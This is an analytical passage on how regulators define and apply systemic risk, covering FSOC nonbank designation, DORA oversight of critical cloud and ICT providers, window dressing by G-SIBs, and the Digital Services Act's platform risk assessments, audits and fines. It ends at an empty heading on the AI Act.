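The Council's guidance has changed with the administration. In 2019, under President Trump, the Council committed to addressing risky activities before considering individual companies for designation, and to weighing costs against benefits and assessing a company's likelihood of distress before designating it. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped all three commitments. On 25 March 2026 it voted to propose going back. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the proposal would largely restore the 2019 framework and make the designation process longer and narrower. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) quote wording under which the Council would designate a company only if an activities-based approach "cannot" or does not deal with the risk. They also note that the Council would, for the first time, consider obstacles to economic growth when it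 identifies risks to financial stability.

The vote was unanimous, according to the US Treasury, and the Council took comments until 14 May 2026. Council member Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports his view that the change would let the Council address risks "at their source" before it considers designating a company. The proposal doesn't alter the Dodd-Frank Act, so a later Council could change the guidance again.

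International bodies have moved in the same direction for insurers. The FSB stopped naming globally systemic insurers in 2022 and relies instead on a framework that covers the whole insurance sector.

### Technology suppliers

A failure at a cloud provider could halt hundreds of banks at the same time, even if they all had plenty of capital. A capital surcharge on each bank would do little about this common exposure. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore covers financial firms' suppliers as well as the firms themselves.

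Any outside company that provides computing, software, data or network services to a financial firm falls under DORA's general rules, but only a "critical" provider comes under direct European oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The decision belongs to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the method as prescriptive and based on four criteria, which Article 31 of the law sets out. The authorities consider:

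- the effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure, given the number of firms that use it and the value of their assets;
- the importance of those firms, including how many systemically important institutions rely on the provider;
- how far the firms depend on the provider for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace, because there are no real alternatives or because moving the data would be slow and costly.

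The last criterion resembles Basel's substitutability category. The others differ because they depend on who the supplier's customers are and what they use it for. A small company that runs one indispensable piece of software for several large banks could qualify, while a much larger one that supplies their office furniture systems would not.

The authorities began by collecting the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed each provider against the criteria, notified those that met them, and gave them a chance to object before the decision became final. The first list, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 providers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies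 and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

According to PwC Legal, Article 31(9) requires the authorities to publish the list and update it every year. A provider left off the list can apply to join it, which may appeal to a company that wants to reassure its banking customers.

Each critical provider gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. It cannot force a provider to follow a recommendation, but if the provider ignores one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is less credible for the largest cloud companies, which were designated as critical partly because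 they are hard to replace.

### What the financial approach gains and loses

A bank that disputes its place among the G-SIBs can recalculate its score, as can anyone else, because the Committee publishes the thirteen indicators for every bank in the sample, the sample totals and the thresholds. A company can also go to court to challenge the body that made the decision, as MetLife did successfully. The law names the system that regulators are trying to protect, so it is clear what the dispute is about.

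This transparency also lets a bank work out which figure to cut and by what date. A bank with a score of 332, for example, needs to lose three points to drop from the third bucket to the second. The indicator for privately traded derivatives makes up one fifteenth of the score, so the bank could do this by cutting that indicator by 45 points. That is 0.45% of the sample's €716 trillion, or about €3.2 trillion in face value. If the bank sheds those contracts by 31 December, its capital requirement falls by 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion for a bank with €1 trillion of them, and it can take the contracts on again in January.

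Regulators call this window dressing, and there is good evidence that it happens. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. Derivatives activity always dips at the end of the year, partly because of holidays and other rules that use the same date, so they isolated the effect of the surcharge by comparing banks close to a bucket threshold, which have the most to gain, with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly until the framework took effect in 2016, when banks near a threshold began to cut their derivatives significantly more. The researchers attribute about half of the year-end dip to the surcharge, a reduction of €30 trillion, or around 5% of global activity. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gave a range of 3% to 5%.

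The €30 trillion is the face value on which the parties calculate payments, and the money at risk is a small fraction of it. The evidence on repos, a form of short-term secured lending, was weaker, but other studies support the main finding. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study by Pliszka and Schlam for Germany's central bank, found that G-SIBs cut certain exposures at year-end about twice as strongly as other large banks. An earlier study of EU banks, which Naylor and colleagues cite, estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements as a result and that three avoided the list altogether.

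The Financial Services Forum, a trade group of the American G-SIBs, disagrees. Its paper *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* argues that data on US banks from 2018 to 2023 show no clear case of systematic window dressing. The group has an interest in this conclusion, and its data begin two years after the framework took effect, so they cannot show whether banks' behaviour changed when it did. American banks may still differ from the global average.

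In its consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee sided with the critics, calling window dressing "unacceptable" and proposing to replace year-end values with averages over the whole year. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on 16 October 2026 and opened a consultation on the method as a whole. Averages would make window dressing far more expensive, since a bank would have to stay smaller for much of the year. They would also require more reporting, although fewer banks may have to report. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must currently disclose their indicators even if they are outside the scoring sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, describes a €350 billion threshold that would cut the number of these additional banks by 60%.

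Using averages won't shorten the method's delay. The buffer that BNP Paribas must hold from January 2028 is based on its figures for the end of 2025. In two years, a bank can change a great deal and a crisis can begin and end. Credit Suisse was on the list in November 2022, and by March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so fast that the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. Credit Suisse belonged on the list because its failure would matter, but the list gave no warning that failure was close because the Committee designed it to exclude that question.

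A different gap appeared the same month. American authorities protected every depositor of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank because they judged that the banks' failures posed a systemic risk. Neither bank was a G-SIB, and neither appears in the Basel Committee's samples. Silicon Valley Bank had lost heavily on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, and so had many of its competitors. A method that scores banks one by one does not measure the risk that many smaller banks get into trouble together.

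The approach also leaves out harm that doesn't pass through the economy. Each of the thirteen indicators is an amount of money, and the definition in the ESRB Regulation covers only economic consequences. If a large bank's lending software turned down applicants across Europe because of where their parents were born, it could wrong millions of people without changing the bank's score.

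## What counts as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act?

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) covers harm that a bank's score leaves out, such as discrimination, but it lists systemic risks without defining the term. Article 34(1) requires very large platforms to identify and assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design or functioning of their service or "from the use made" of it, and then names four categories. Lawyers therefore have to work out what makes a risk systemic from the list, the recitals and a few recent court rulings.

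### The four categories

| Article 34(1) | What platforms must assess | Examples in the recitals |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The spread of illegal content | Child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech, sales of dangerous or counterfeit products (recital 80) |
| (b) | Negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and consumer protection | False complaints meant to silence someone, interfaces that exploit children's inexperience (recital 81) |
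| (c) | Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security | None (recital 82) |
| (d) | Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being | Coordinated disinformation about health, designs that encourage addiction (recital 83) |

Illegal content means any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or through a related activity such as selling a product. Both a threat and a listing for an unsafe toy count. Participants in the 2023 workshop that Sullivan and Pielemeier describe asked whose law applies when countries disagree. Content is illegal if it breaks one country's law, provided that law complies with EU law. But the Act doesn't settle how much weight a platform should give to content that is illegal in one member state but lawful in the other 26.

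The fundamental rights category is the broadest. According to Sullivan and Pielemeier, the original proposal focused on privacy and freedom of expression, but interest groups had other rights added during the negotiations until the category was close to a general human rights assessment. Fundamental rights traditionally bind public authorities, and Hacker and colleagues call it controversial that the Act presupposes they also apply between a company and its users. The rights can also conflict. For example, a platform that deletes every post someone complains about protects reputations but lets anyone silence a critic with a false complaint.

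Recital 82, on elections and civic discourse, is a single sentence that mostly repeats Article 34(1). Hacker and colleagues attribute the lack of guidance to disagreement among the member states about what platforms should do about political speech. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin observes in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* that there is nevertheless a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks. Article 34(1) does not mention disinformation, much of which is lawful, but under recital 84 platforms should also consider lawful content that contributes to the listed risks. They don't have to delete this content and may respond by recommending it less.

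Lawyers disagree about whether the list is complete. Article 34(1) requires assessments to "include" the four categories, which suggests that there could be others, and Hacker and colleagues describe the list as non-exhaustive. Palumbo finds hints that it is complete in the Amazon judgment, where the judges repeatedly refer to the risks in points (a) to (d) and mention no others. In a reply, *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) objects that those may have been the only risks relevant to the case. His caution seems right, since nobody had asked the court to decide the point. The fundamental rights category is itself open-ended, so the dispute matters mainly for harm that no right clearly covers, such as damage to the environment.

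### What platforms must examine

Article 34(2) lists five factors that can influence these risks:

- recommender systems and other algorithms
- content moderation
- terms and conditions, and how the platform enforces them
- the systems that select and display advertisements
- the platform's use of data

Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages.

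Job advertising shows why the list covers systems as well as content. An employer might place a lawful job advertisement with no preference for men or women. If the platform's software shows it to the people most likely to click, and past clicks came mostly from men, few women will see it, even though a moderator would find nothing wrong with the advertisement itself. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the first official annual report on systemic risks, published in November 2025, gave job advertisements shown along gender lines as an example of discrimination.

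A platform must assess its risks every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must consider both the severity and the probability of each risk, whereas the Basel Committee's score for banks deliberately leaves probability out. Recital 79 suggests judging severity by how many people the harm could affect, whether it is reversible and how hard it would be to put right. There is no formula for combining these factors, and no score above which a risk becomes systemic.

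### The threshold of 45 million users

Only the threshold in Article 33 is a number, so companies have fought over how to count users. A person becomes an active user as soon as a platform shows them information that it hosts for somebody else, even if they have no account and buy nothing.

The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods but counts as an online platform only because it also lets other sellers use its site. Zalando put its users at 30 million, based on the value of those sellers' sales, while the Commission counted 83 million. The General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the judges did so because Zalando could not tell which of the 83 million had seen other sellers' information. Zalando also argued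 that its "highly curated" business posed no systemic risk, but Palumbo notes that the court saw no need to check whether a particular service actually poses one.

Whether the adult site Stripchat met the user threshold depended on one disputed deduction. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Stripchat's owner, Technius, reported about 31 million users after removing 49% of visitors on the ground that they had looked at one page and left. The Commission thought that an earlier step had already excluded such visitors. Without the deduction the figure was about 62 million, which was above the threshold. Technius later recalculated the figure as 37 million, but the General Court ruled on 14 October 2026 that figures produced after the Commission's decision could not undo it. The Commission has power to prescribe a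 counting method by delegated act but has not done so, and the court held that the law was clear enough without one.

Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users but challenged the threshold itself. Since the EU legislature has wide discretion in such matters, the General Court (2025) would have intervened only if the rule had been "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon argued that advertisements and reviews on a shopping site are mainly about products, and so pose no risk to areas such as elections or public health. The judges pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which prohibit political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children in dangerous situations. These rules suggest that such material could be posted on the site.

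Amazon also claimed that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. The court answered that even if this were true, good controls in the past would not rule out future failures, and a failure on a site of this size could expose a large part of the EU's population to illegal goods. The court thus treated the number of users as a measure of how many people a failure could reach, without showing that failures are more likely on large sites.

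The threshold also misses some platforms with great influence in one country. A social network used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would still fall short of 45 million users. Amazon raised this problem, using elections as its example of a national risk. The judges replied that the EU has a democratic process of its own, and that a platform present in only one country is less likely to cause systemic risks at EU level. That is a reasonable defence of a rule about risks "in the Union", but it doesn't address the risk to a Polish election.

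Finally, Amazon asked why online shops that sell only their own goods escape these duties. The court answered that such shops know what they publish, while millions of sellers post on Amazon. Platforms do not know everything on their sites and can help spread illegal content without being liable, because the law exempts them when they don't know about it.

These rulings show that the 45 million threshold is lawful, not that it is the best place to draw the line, and they are not final. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reports that Amazon has appealed too. The Commission has also appealed, although it won. It objects to the judges having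 let Amazon contest the law's validity in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Court of Justice agrees, it could dispose of the case without ruling on what "systemic" means. Technius can appeal until late December 2026.

### One defamatory post, and two thousand

The threshold determines who has to assess systemic risks, but not which harms count. Suppose a user of a social network with 100 million EU users falsely accuses a named dentist of stealing from patients, and thirty people see the post. Other users have posted 2,000 similar accusations against other people. The network's ranking system favours posts that attract comments, and accusations attract a lot of them, so each of these 2,000 posts reaches 30,000 people on average. Together they get 60 million views, compared with 60,000 if each had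 reached only thirty people.

Lawyers and researchers have suggested three ways of reading "systemic", and they give different answers here.

On the widest reading, any listed harm counts once a service is large enough. Point (a) covers the spread of illegal content, which generally includes defamation, and doesn't require that the content be widespread or that the platform caused it. The accusation against the dentist would therefore count, as would the other 2,000, although a platform assessing risks in proportion to their severity would give one post hardly any weight. But on this reading, the word "systemic" adds nothing to the threshold of 45 million users.

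The General Court takes a similar but slightly narrower approach, requiring that the risk could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Thirty readers fall far short of that. But a platform has to assess the general risk of defamation on its service, and 60 million views would make that risk hard to dismiss. Hacker and colleagues also find such a requirement in recital 80, which cites illegal content that may spread "rapidly and widely" as an example of a significant systemic risk.

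Others hold that a harm is systemic only if the service's design causes or amplifies it. PPC Land, for example, treats a single piece of illegal content as a matter for moderators, and its spread by the recommender system, the advertising system and the interface as a systemic risk. On this view, the 2,000 ranked posts would count as a systemic risk and the dentist's case would not. Article 34(1) refers to design and "algorithmic systems", and the platform controls all five factors in Article 34(2). A platform could also measure its design's effect by showing some users their posts in chronological order and comparing how far the accusations spread.

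But Article 34(1) also covers risks from "the use made" of a service. Suppose the network had no ranking system, and users posted two million accusations that reached thirty people each. There would again be 60 million views, but a thousand times as many victims. It would be odd to deny that this is a systemic risk just because no algorithm spread the posts. One could reply that failing to remove the posts is a fault in how the service functions, but then almost any harm on the platform would qualify. Hacker and colleagues raise the further difficulty that "system" could mean the whole platform, one recommender system, the advertising software or the wider online environment.

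On the narrowest view, a harm is systemic only if it damages some wider system, such as an election or public health. Whether the posts qualify then depends on whom they accuse. If the victims are 2,000 unconnected dentists and teachers, the harm is large but consists of individual wrongs, whereas if they are candidates for local councils and some withdraw because of the abuse, it has damaged an election. Category (c) fits this view well, and recital 76 refers to "societal risks". But category (d) includes harm to "the person's physical and mental well-being", and illegal content can harm thousands of people without damaging any institution.

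*Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment under the DSA* (Broughton Micova and Calef, 2023) uses ideas from finance to describe a system as a set of core and peripheral players, connected directly or indirectly by links of different strength. For example, an accusation might begin on a small forum, reach a social network through an account with a million followers, and end up in a newspaper. The forum is a peripheral player and the account is a core one, so limiting how fast the account's posts spread may do more good than deleting the original post.

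The Amazon judgment rules out using links of this kind as an entry test, but they can still help a platform trace how harm spreads. Stanescu defends the comparison with finance on a different ground, arguing that in both fields the law singles out large companies, requires them to act before harm occurs and gives legislators wide discretion. This similarity concerns how the EU supervises companies and leaves open which harms supervisors should look for.

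Sustainability is a hard case for all these approaches. Hacker and colleagues report that Kaesling and Wolf use it to show how difficult it is to separate a systemic risk from a local or isolated one. Suppose a marketplace's recommendations persuade millions of people to buy clothes that they wear twice. The design contributes to the damage, many people are involved, and the climate is a system. But each purchase does very little damage, the marketplace causes a small part of the total, and the Act's list of risks does not include the environment. A platform might have to assess the effect on public health but could leave out its other effects.

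Hacker and colleagues summarise Griffin's work as suggesting that legal interpretation alone will not resolve such cases, because turning broad, value-laden terms into specific measures involves political choices. Still, the General Court's reading, under which a listed harm counts if it could reach a significant part of the population, has the most support in the text and the rulings. The factors in Article 34(2) are better understood as things for a platform to examine when looking for risks than as a condition for a risk to be systemic. Damage to a wider system is one of several kinds of harm on the list.

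This broad meaning covers unsafe toys, discrimination and addictive designs, none of which has to spread from one company to another. But nobody knows how much harm is too much. Broughton Micova and Calef point out that finance has a calculable benchmark for failure, while the EU has no agreed idea of what a good outcome would be in many of the DSA's risk areas. Some researchers are less troubled by the vagueness. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that outside researchers were able and willing to contribute possible cases, and that many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual. However, finding cases is easier than judging a platform's response to them. If the network changed its ranking system and cut the 60 million views to 20 million, Article 34 would give no way to tell whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

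## How have platforms and the Commission applied the Digital Services Act's risk duties?

Article 34 sets no acceptable level of risk, so each platform has had to devise its own way of rating its risks. The Commission has fined two marketplaces whose assessments it found inadequate, and it accuses TikTok and Meta of similar failures.

### The yearly cycle

A very large platform goes through four steps every year:

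1. It assesses its systemic risks (Article 34). The first assessment is due when the duties begin to apply, four months after designation, and the platform must keep the supporting documents for three years.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks (Article 35). The Act suggests, for example, changing a recommender system, checking users' ages or labelling synthetic images. The platform must also consider how its measures affect users' rights, since deleting too much lawful content is itself a risk.
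3. An independent firm audits its compliance (Article 37). The platform then has a month to explain what it has done about the auditor's recommendations.
4. It publishes the assessment, the audit and its response to the audit (Article 42).

Under Article 40, researchers who pass a vetting procedure can also request data that platforms do not publish. The detailed rules for these requests date from 29 October 2025, according to PPC Land. Article 35(2) requires the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators sit, to work with the Commission on a yearly report covering the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

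The first 19 services had to comply from late August 2023, but the public saw no reports until November 2024. A second batch of reports followed a year later, and some platforms had still not published their newest reports at the start of December 2026.

### What the assessments contain

Most social media platforms rate each risk twice. The "inherent" rating combines the risk's severity and probability without safeguards, and the "residual" rating is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares how platforms did this in the first two rounds of risk assessments. In 2024, for example, Pinterest rated the probability of illegal content spreading as "possible" and the severity as "significant". That made the inherent risk medium, which Pinterest judged its safeguards reduced to low.

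Other platforms rate severity on different scales. Snapchat has three levels, Pinterest has four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X have five, while Google has no scale. They also judge severity on different grounds. Of X and Meta, only X considers whether a harm can be put right, and only Meta considers which groups it affects.

A residual score, which rates the risk left after safeguards, can hide how much a platform depends on those safeguards. In its 2024 ratings, Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 before safeguards and intellectual property breaches in tier 2. After safeguards, both were in tier 2, but the first rating depends heavily on Facebook's detection systems and would rise sharply if they failed. Readers also can't tell whether tier 2 at Facebook is a higher or lower risk than "low" at Pinterest.

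Few platforms define systemic risk, and those that do mostly repeat the Act. X went further in 2024, describing itself as one of many platforms that "bad actors" can misuse and saying that many of its risks are extensions of offline risks. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to the people who abuse its service, although the Act also covers risks from a platform's own design.

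### Can anyone compare the reports?

Nobody can check every post on a large platform, so assessors and auditors examine a sample, and their results depend on how they choose it. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) compared the sampling in 19 assessment and audit reports from 2023 and found large differences in depth, rigour and transparency. For instance, Booking.com worked from scenarios, while Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, started from human rights.

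*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed the assessments that eight social media platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, used the same approach. The study attributes the differences to a lack of official guidance on method.

Two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, looked more closely at whether outsiders could tell if the platforms' measures worked. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) covers the November 2025 reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X, but only their treatment of elections and civic discourse. The groups scored each company on a five-point scale against four benchmarks:

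- how far it analyses its own design as a source of risk
- how broadly it understands civic discourse
- whether outsiders can evaluate its measures
- how open it is about its staff and the people it consults

On the third benchmark, Meta scored "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak". The groups found that platforms listed many measures but disclosed no measurable outcomes and no baselines (the level of a problem before a measure takes effect). If a platform starts labelling false claims about polling dates, for example, readers need to know how many views such claims received before and after the change. Ideally they would also see the figures for a group of users who saw no labels, since views might have fallen anyway after the election.

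The scores are the groups' own judgement and cover only one of the Act's four risk categories. Platforms can leave confidential material out of the published versions of their reports, so the Commission may have figures that researchers lack. Even so, the studies all found reports that were hard to compare, despite using different samples and asking different questions.

The newest reports are also harder to compare with those from earlier years, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one document with 45% fewer pages and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, XVideos and Shein also changed their scoring. But the reports cover more kinds of harm. Most companies called AI an emerging threat in 2025, but they now consider generative AI across all their risks.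 Google added the risk that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime.

Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running and rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. AliExpress rated fraud on its marketplace "very low", but FTI found that it had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

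Many auditors gave no opinion on matters that regulators were investigating, because they could not see the regulators' evidence. KPMG did not assess how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of Shein. The public therefore gets no independent opinion on some of the issues where regulators already suspect a problem.

### The Board's reports

The Board published its first report on systemic risks on 18 November 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* lists mental health, the protection of minors and emerging technologies such as generative AI among the report's main subjects. The report also links scams to deceptive advertising and fake reviews.

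The European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on assessments by 23 platforms and two search engines for its second report, dated 1 July 2026. All 25 services reported risks from illegal content, and nearly all reported illegal or unsafe products. The Board counts risks to minors among the most prominent and recurrent, including grooming, harmful content, unsafe account settings and addictive design. It says that business models built on maximising the time people spend on a service can lead to design choices that make such risks worse. It also says that generative AI aggravates risks, for example by letting sellers produce realistic fake reviews in large numbers.

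Neither report ranks the risks or identifies best practices, although Article 35(2) requires the latter. The Board says that later editions will aim to do so. Watolla criticised the first report as a descriptive compilation, and the same applies to the second, which also states that it is not guidance on Articles 34 and 35. Watolla also says the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, but this seems mistaken, because the sentence she quotes excludes those risks. The Board repeats the sentence in the second report and explains that a risk of harm is different from harm that has occurred.

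### The cases so far

One early case on the risk duties ended without a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

| Company | Alleged or established fault | Stage in early December 2026 |
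|---|---|---|
| Temu | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products | Fined €200 million on 28 May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Inadequate assessment of the same risk, and failure to reduce it | Fined €550 million on 20 July 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 |
| TikTok | A feed that repeats potentially harmful content | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 |
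| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 |
| Shein | Illegal products, addictive design and opaque recommendations | Proceedings opened on 17 February 2026 |

Preliminary findings are formal accusations, which a company can answer before the Commission decides. The Commission is also investigating whether X assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot before deploying it.

### Temu and AliExpress

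The Temu decision concerns only the duty to assess risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace. Temu also did not properly examine how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

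To check Temu's estimate of the risk, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. The testers looked at only a few categories, so the results don't show the share of illegal products on the whole site. They are still strong evidence that Temu had underestimated the risk, especially since data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories those authorities tested.

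Temu disagreed with the decision, Jahangir reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). It still had to submit a plan to correct its assessment, and the Board adopted an opinion on the plan on 24 September, according to InfoCom's *Οι βασικοί άξονες συζήτησης της 20ης συνεδρίασης του Ευρωπαϊκού Συμβουλίου Ψηφιακών Υπηρεσιών* (2026).

AliExpress, which had 193 million European users in 2025, received the largest fine under the Act so far, €550 million. The Commission found that it had not adequately assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products and had overestimated how well its system detected and removed them, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. The company also broke the separate duty to reduce the risk. The Commission lowered the fine because the law was new. AliExpress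 called the fine disproportionate and reportedly plans to appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

The risk duties are easier to apply to marketplaces than to feeds of lawful videos. A charger either passes a safety test or fails it, so the Commission can compare a company's risk estimate with what shoppers actually receive.

### Feeds and scam advertisements

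In February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, which in its view can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had the $186 billion turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

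The November findings concern "rabbit holes". If someone repeatedly watches weight-loss videos, TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission thinks such repetition can worsen anxiety or an existing eating disorder. It also found that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the system gives more weight to how long people watch. It wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want, according to advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*. TikTok rejects these findings too.

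TikTok had included the problem in its 2025 assessment under the name "Concentrated Content", but it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covered extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the inherent risk medium-high and the residual risk medium. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the evidence for the lower rating doesn't match the measure. TikTok's main safeguard spreads out similar videos that break no rule, but has no stated limit on repetition. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that do break its rules, for example on suicide and self-harm. Those figures don't measure how often users are shown one permitted video after another on the same theme, such as loneliness.

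Meta's defence against the scam findings has a similar weakness. The Commission says that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated content to show public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. Meta identified the risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk stayed largely unchanged, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

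Meta replied that it took down more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Those figures don't show how many advertisements got through or how many people saw the others before Meta removed them. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita gave Meta an example of how scammers avoid detection. In early 2025, almost 60 fraudulent pages bought more than 570 advertisements, which drew nearly a million views, and almost half of the advertisements ran for four hours or less.

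### Cases about other duties

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025 for breaches of duties other than risk management. According to PPC Land, the three breaches were a deceptive verification design, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers' access to data. The duties X breached are more specific than the risk duties, so the Commission could find a breach without deciding whether X had rated a risk correctly. In October 2025 the Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researcher access and the reporting of moderation.

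Meta settled a different case a few days before the scam findings by promising, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. The Commission has issued only three fines so far, to X, Temu and AliExpress, though it has made preliminary findings in 20 cases, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission too hesitant, but it says that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

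### A list without a definition

Because the Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks is open, companies have been able to add chatbots, AI-generated fraud and the recruitment of children to their assessments without any amendment to the Act. The list also covers discrimination and damage to elections, which none of the indicators for global banks would measure.

The EU has no common measure of the risks platforms pose, so each platform can choose its own scale and change it the next year. Banks all report the same figures, which lets one bank recalculate another's score. Common indicators can still be gamed, as when banks trimmed their derivatives at year-end, but the shared figures at least allowed supervisors to detect the trimming. Platforms also decide how to describe the cause of a risk, and although they know their own designs best, they also have the strongest reason to overlook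 the faults. Liberties and EPD found that platforms mostly blamed "bad actors" for harm to elections and rarely examined whether their own ranking systems or payments to creators contributed.

Defenders of the approach reply that regulators did not know enough in 2022 to write a good formula. In their report on their 2023 workshop, Sullivan and Pielemeier argued that the ambiguity also left room for flexibility and experimentation, and that companies could become more consistent by building on established human rights methods. Even Liberties and EPD accept that a rigid template in the first round might have hidden some problems.

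On this view, guidance and enforcement can make the duties more precise over time. Some evidence supports this. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, concludes from the AliExpress decision that platforms must support their assessments with robust evidence and meaningful metrics.

However, there is little sign that the reports become comparable without such pressure. Several companies changed their scales in 2026, and the September paper *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) still reports a lack of methods for assessing systemic risk under the Act. The defence is therefore strongest where the Commission has set its own benchmark.

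Some critics want fixed rules instead. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that safer design needs binding requirements. In September 2026 the Commission proposed some in the EU Kids Act. The proposal would bar children under 13 from having their own accounts on certain social media and video services, allow those aged 13 and 14 limited accounts under parental supervision, and let older teenagers sign up independently. A regulator could check compliance with these age rules far more easily than it could check a risk rating of "medium", but the rules would not protect adults from losing their savings to fake advertisements.

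## What does the AI Act's definition of systemic risk require?

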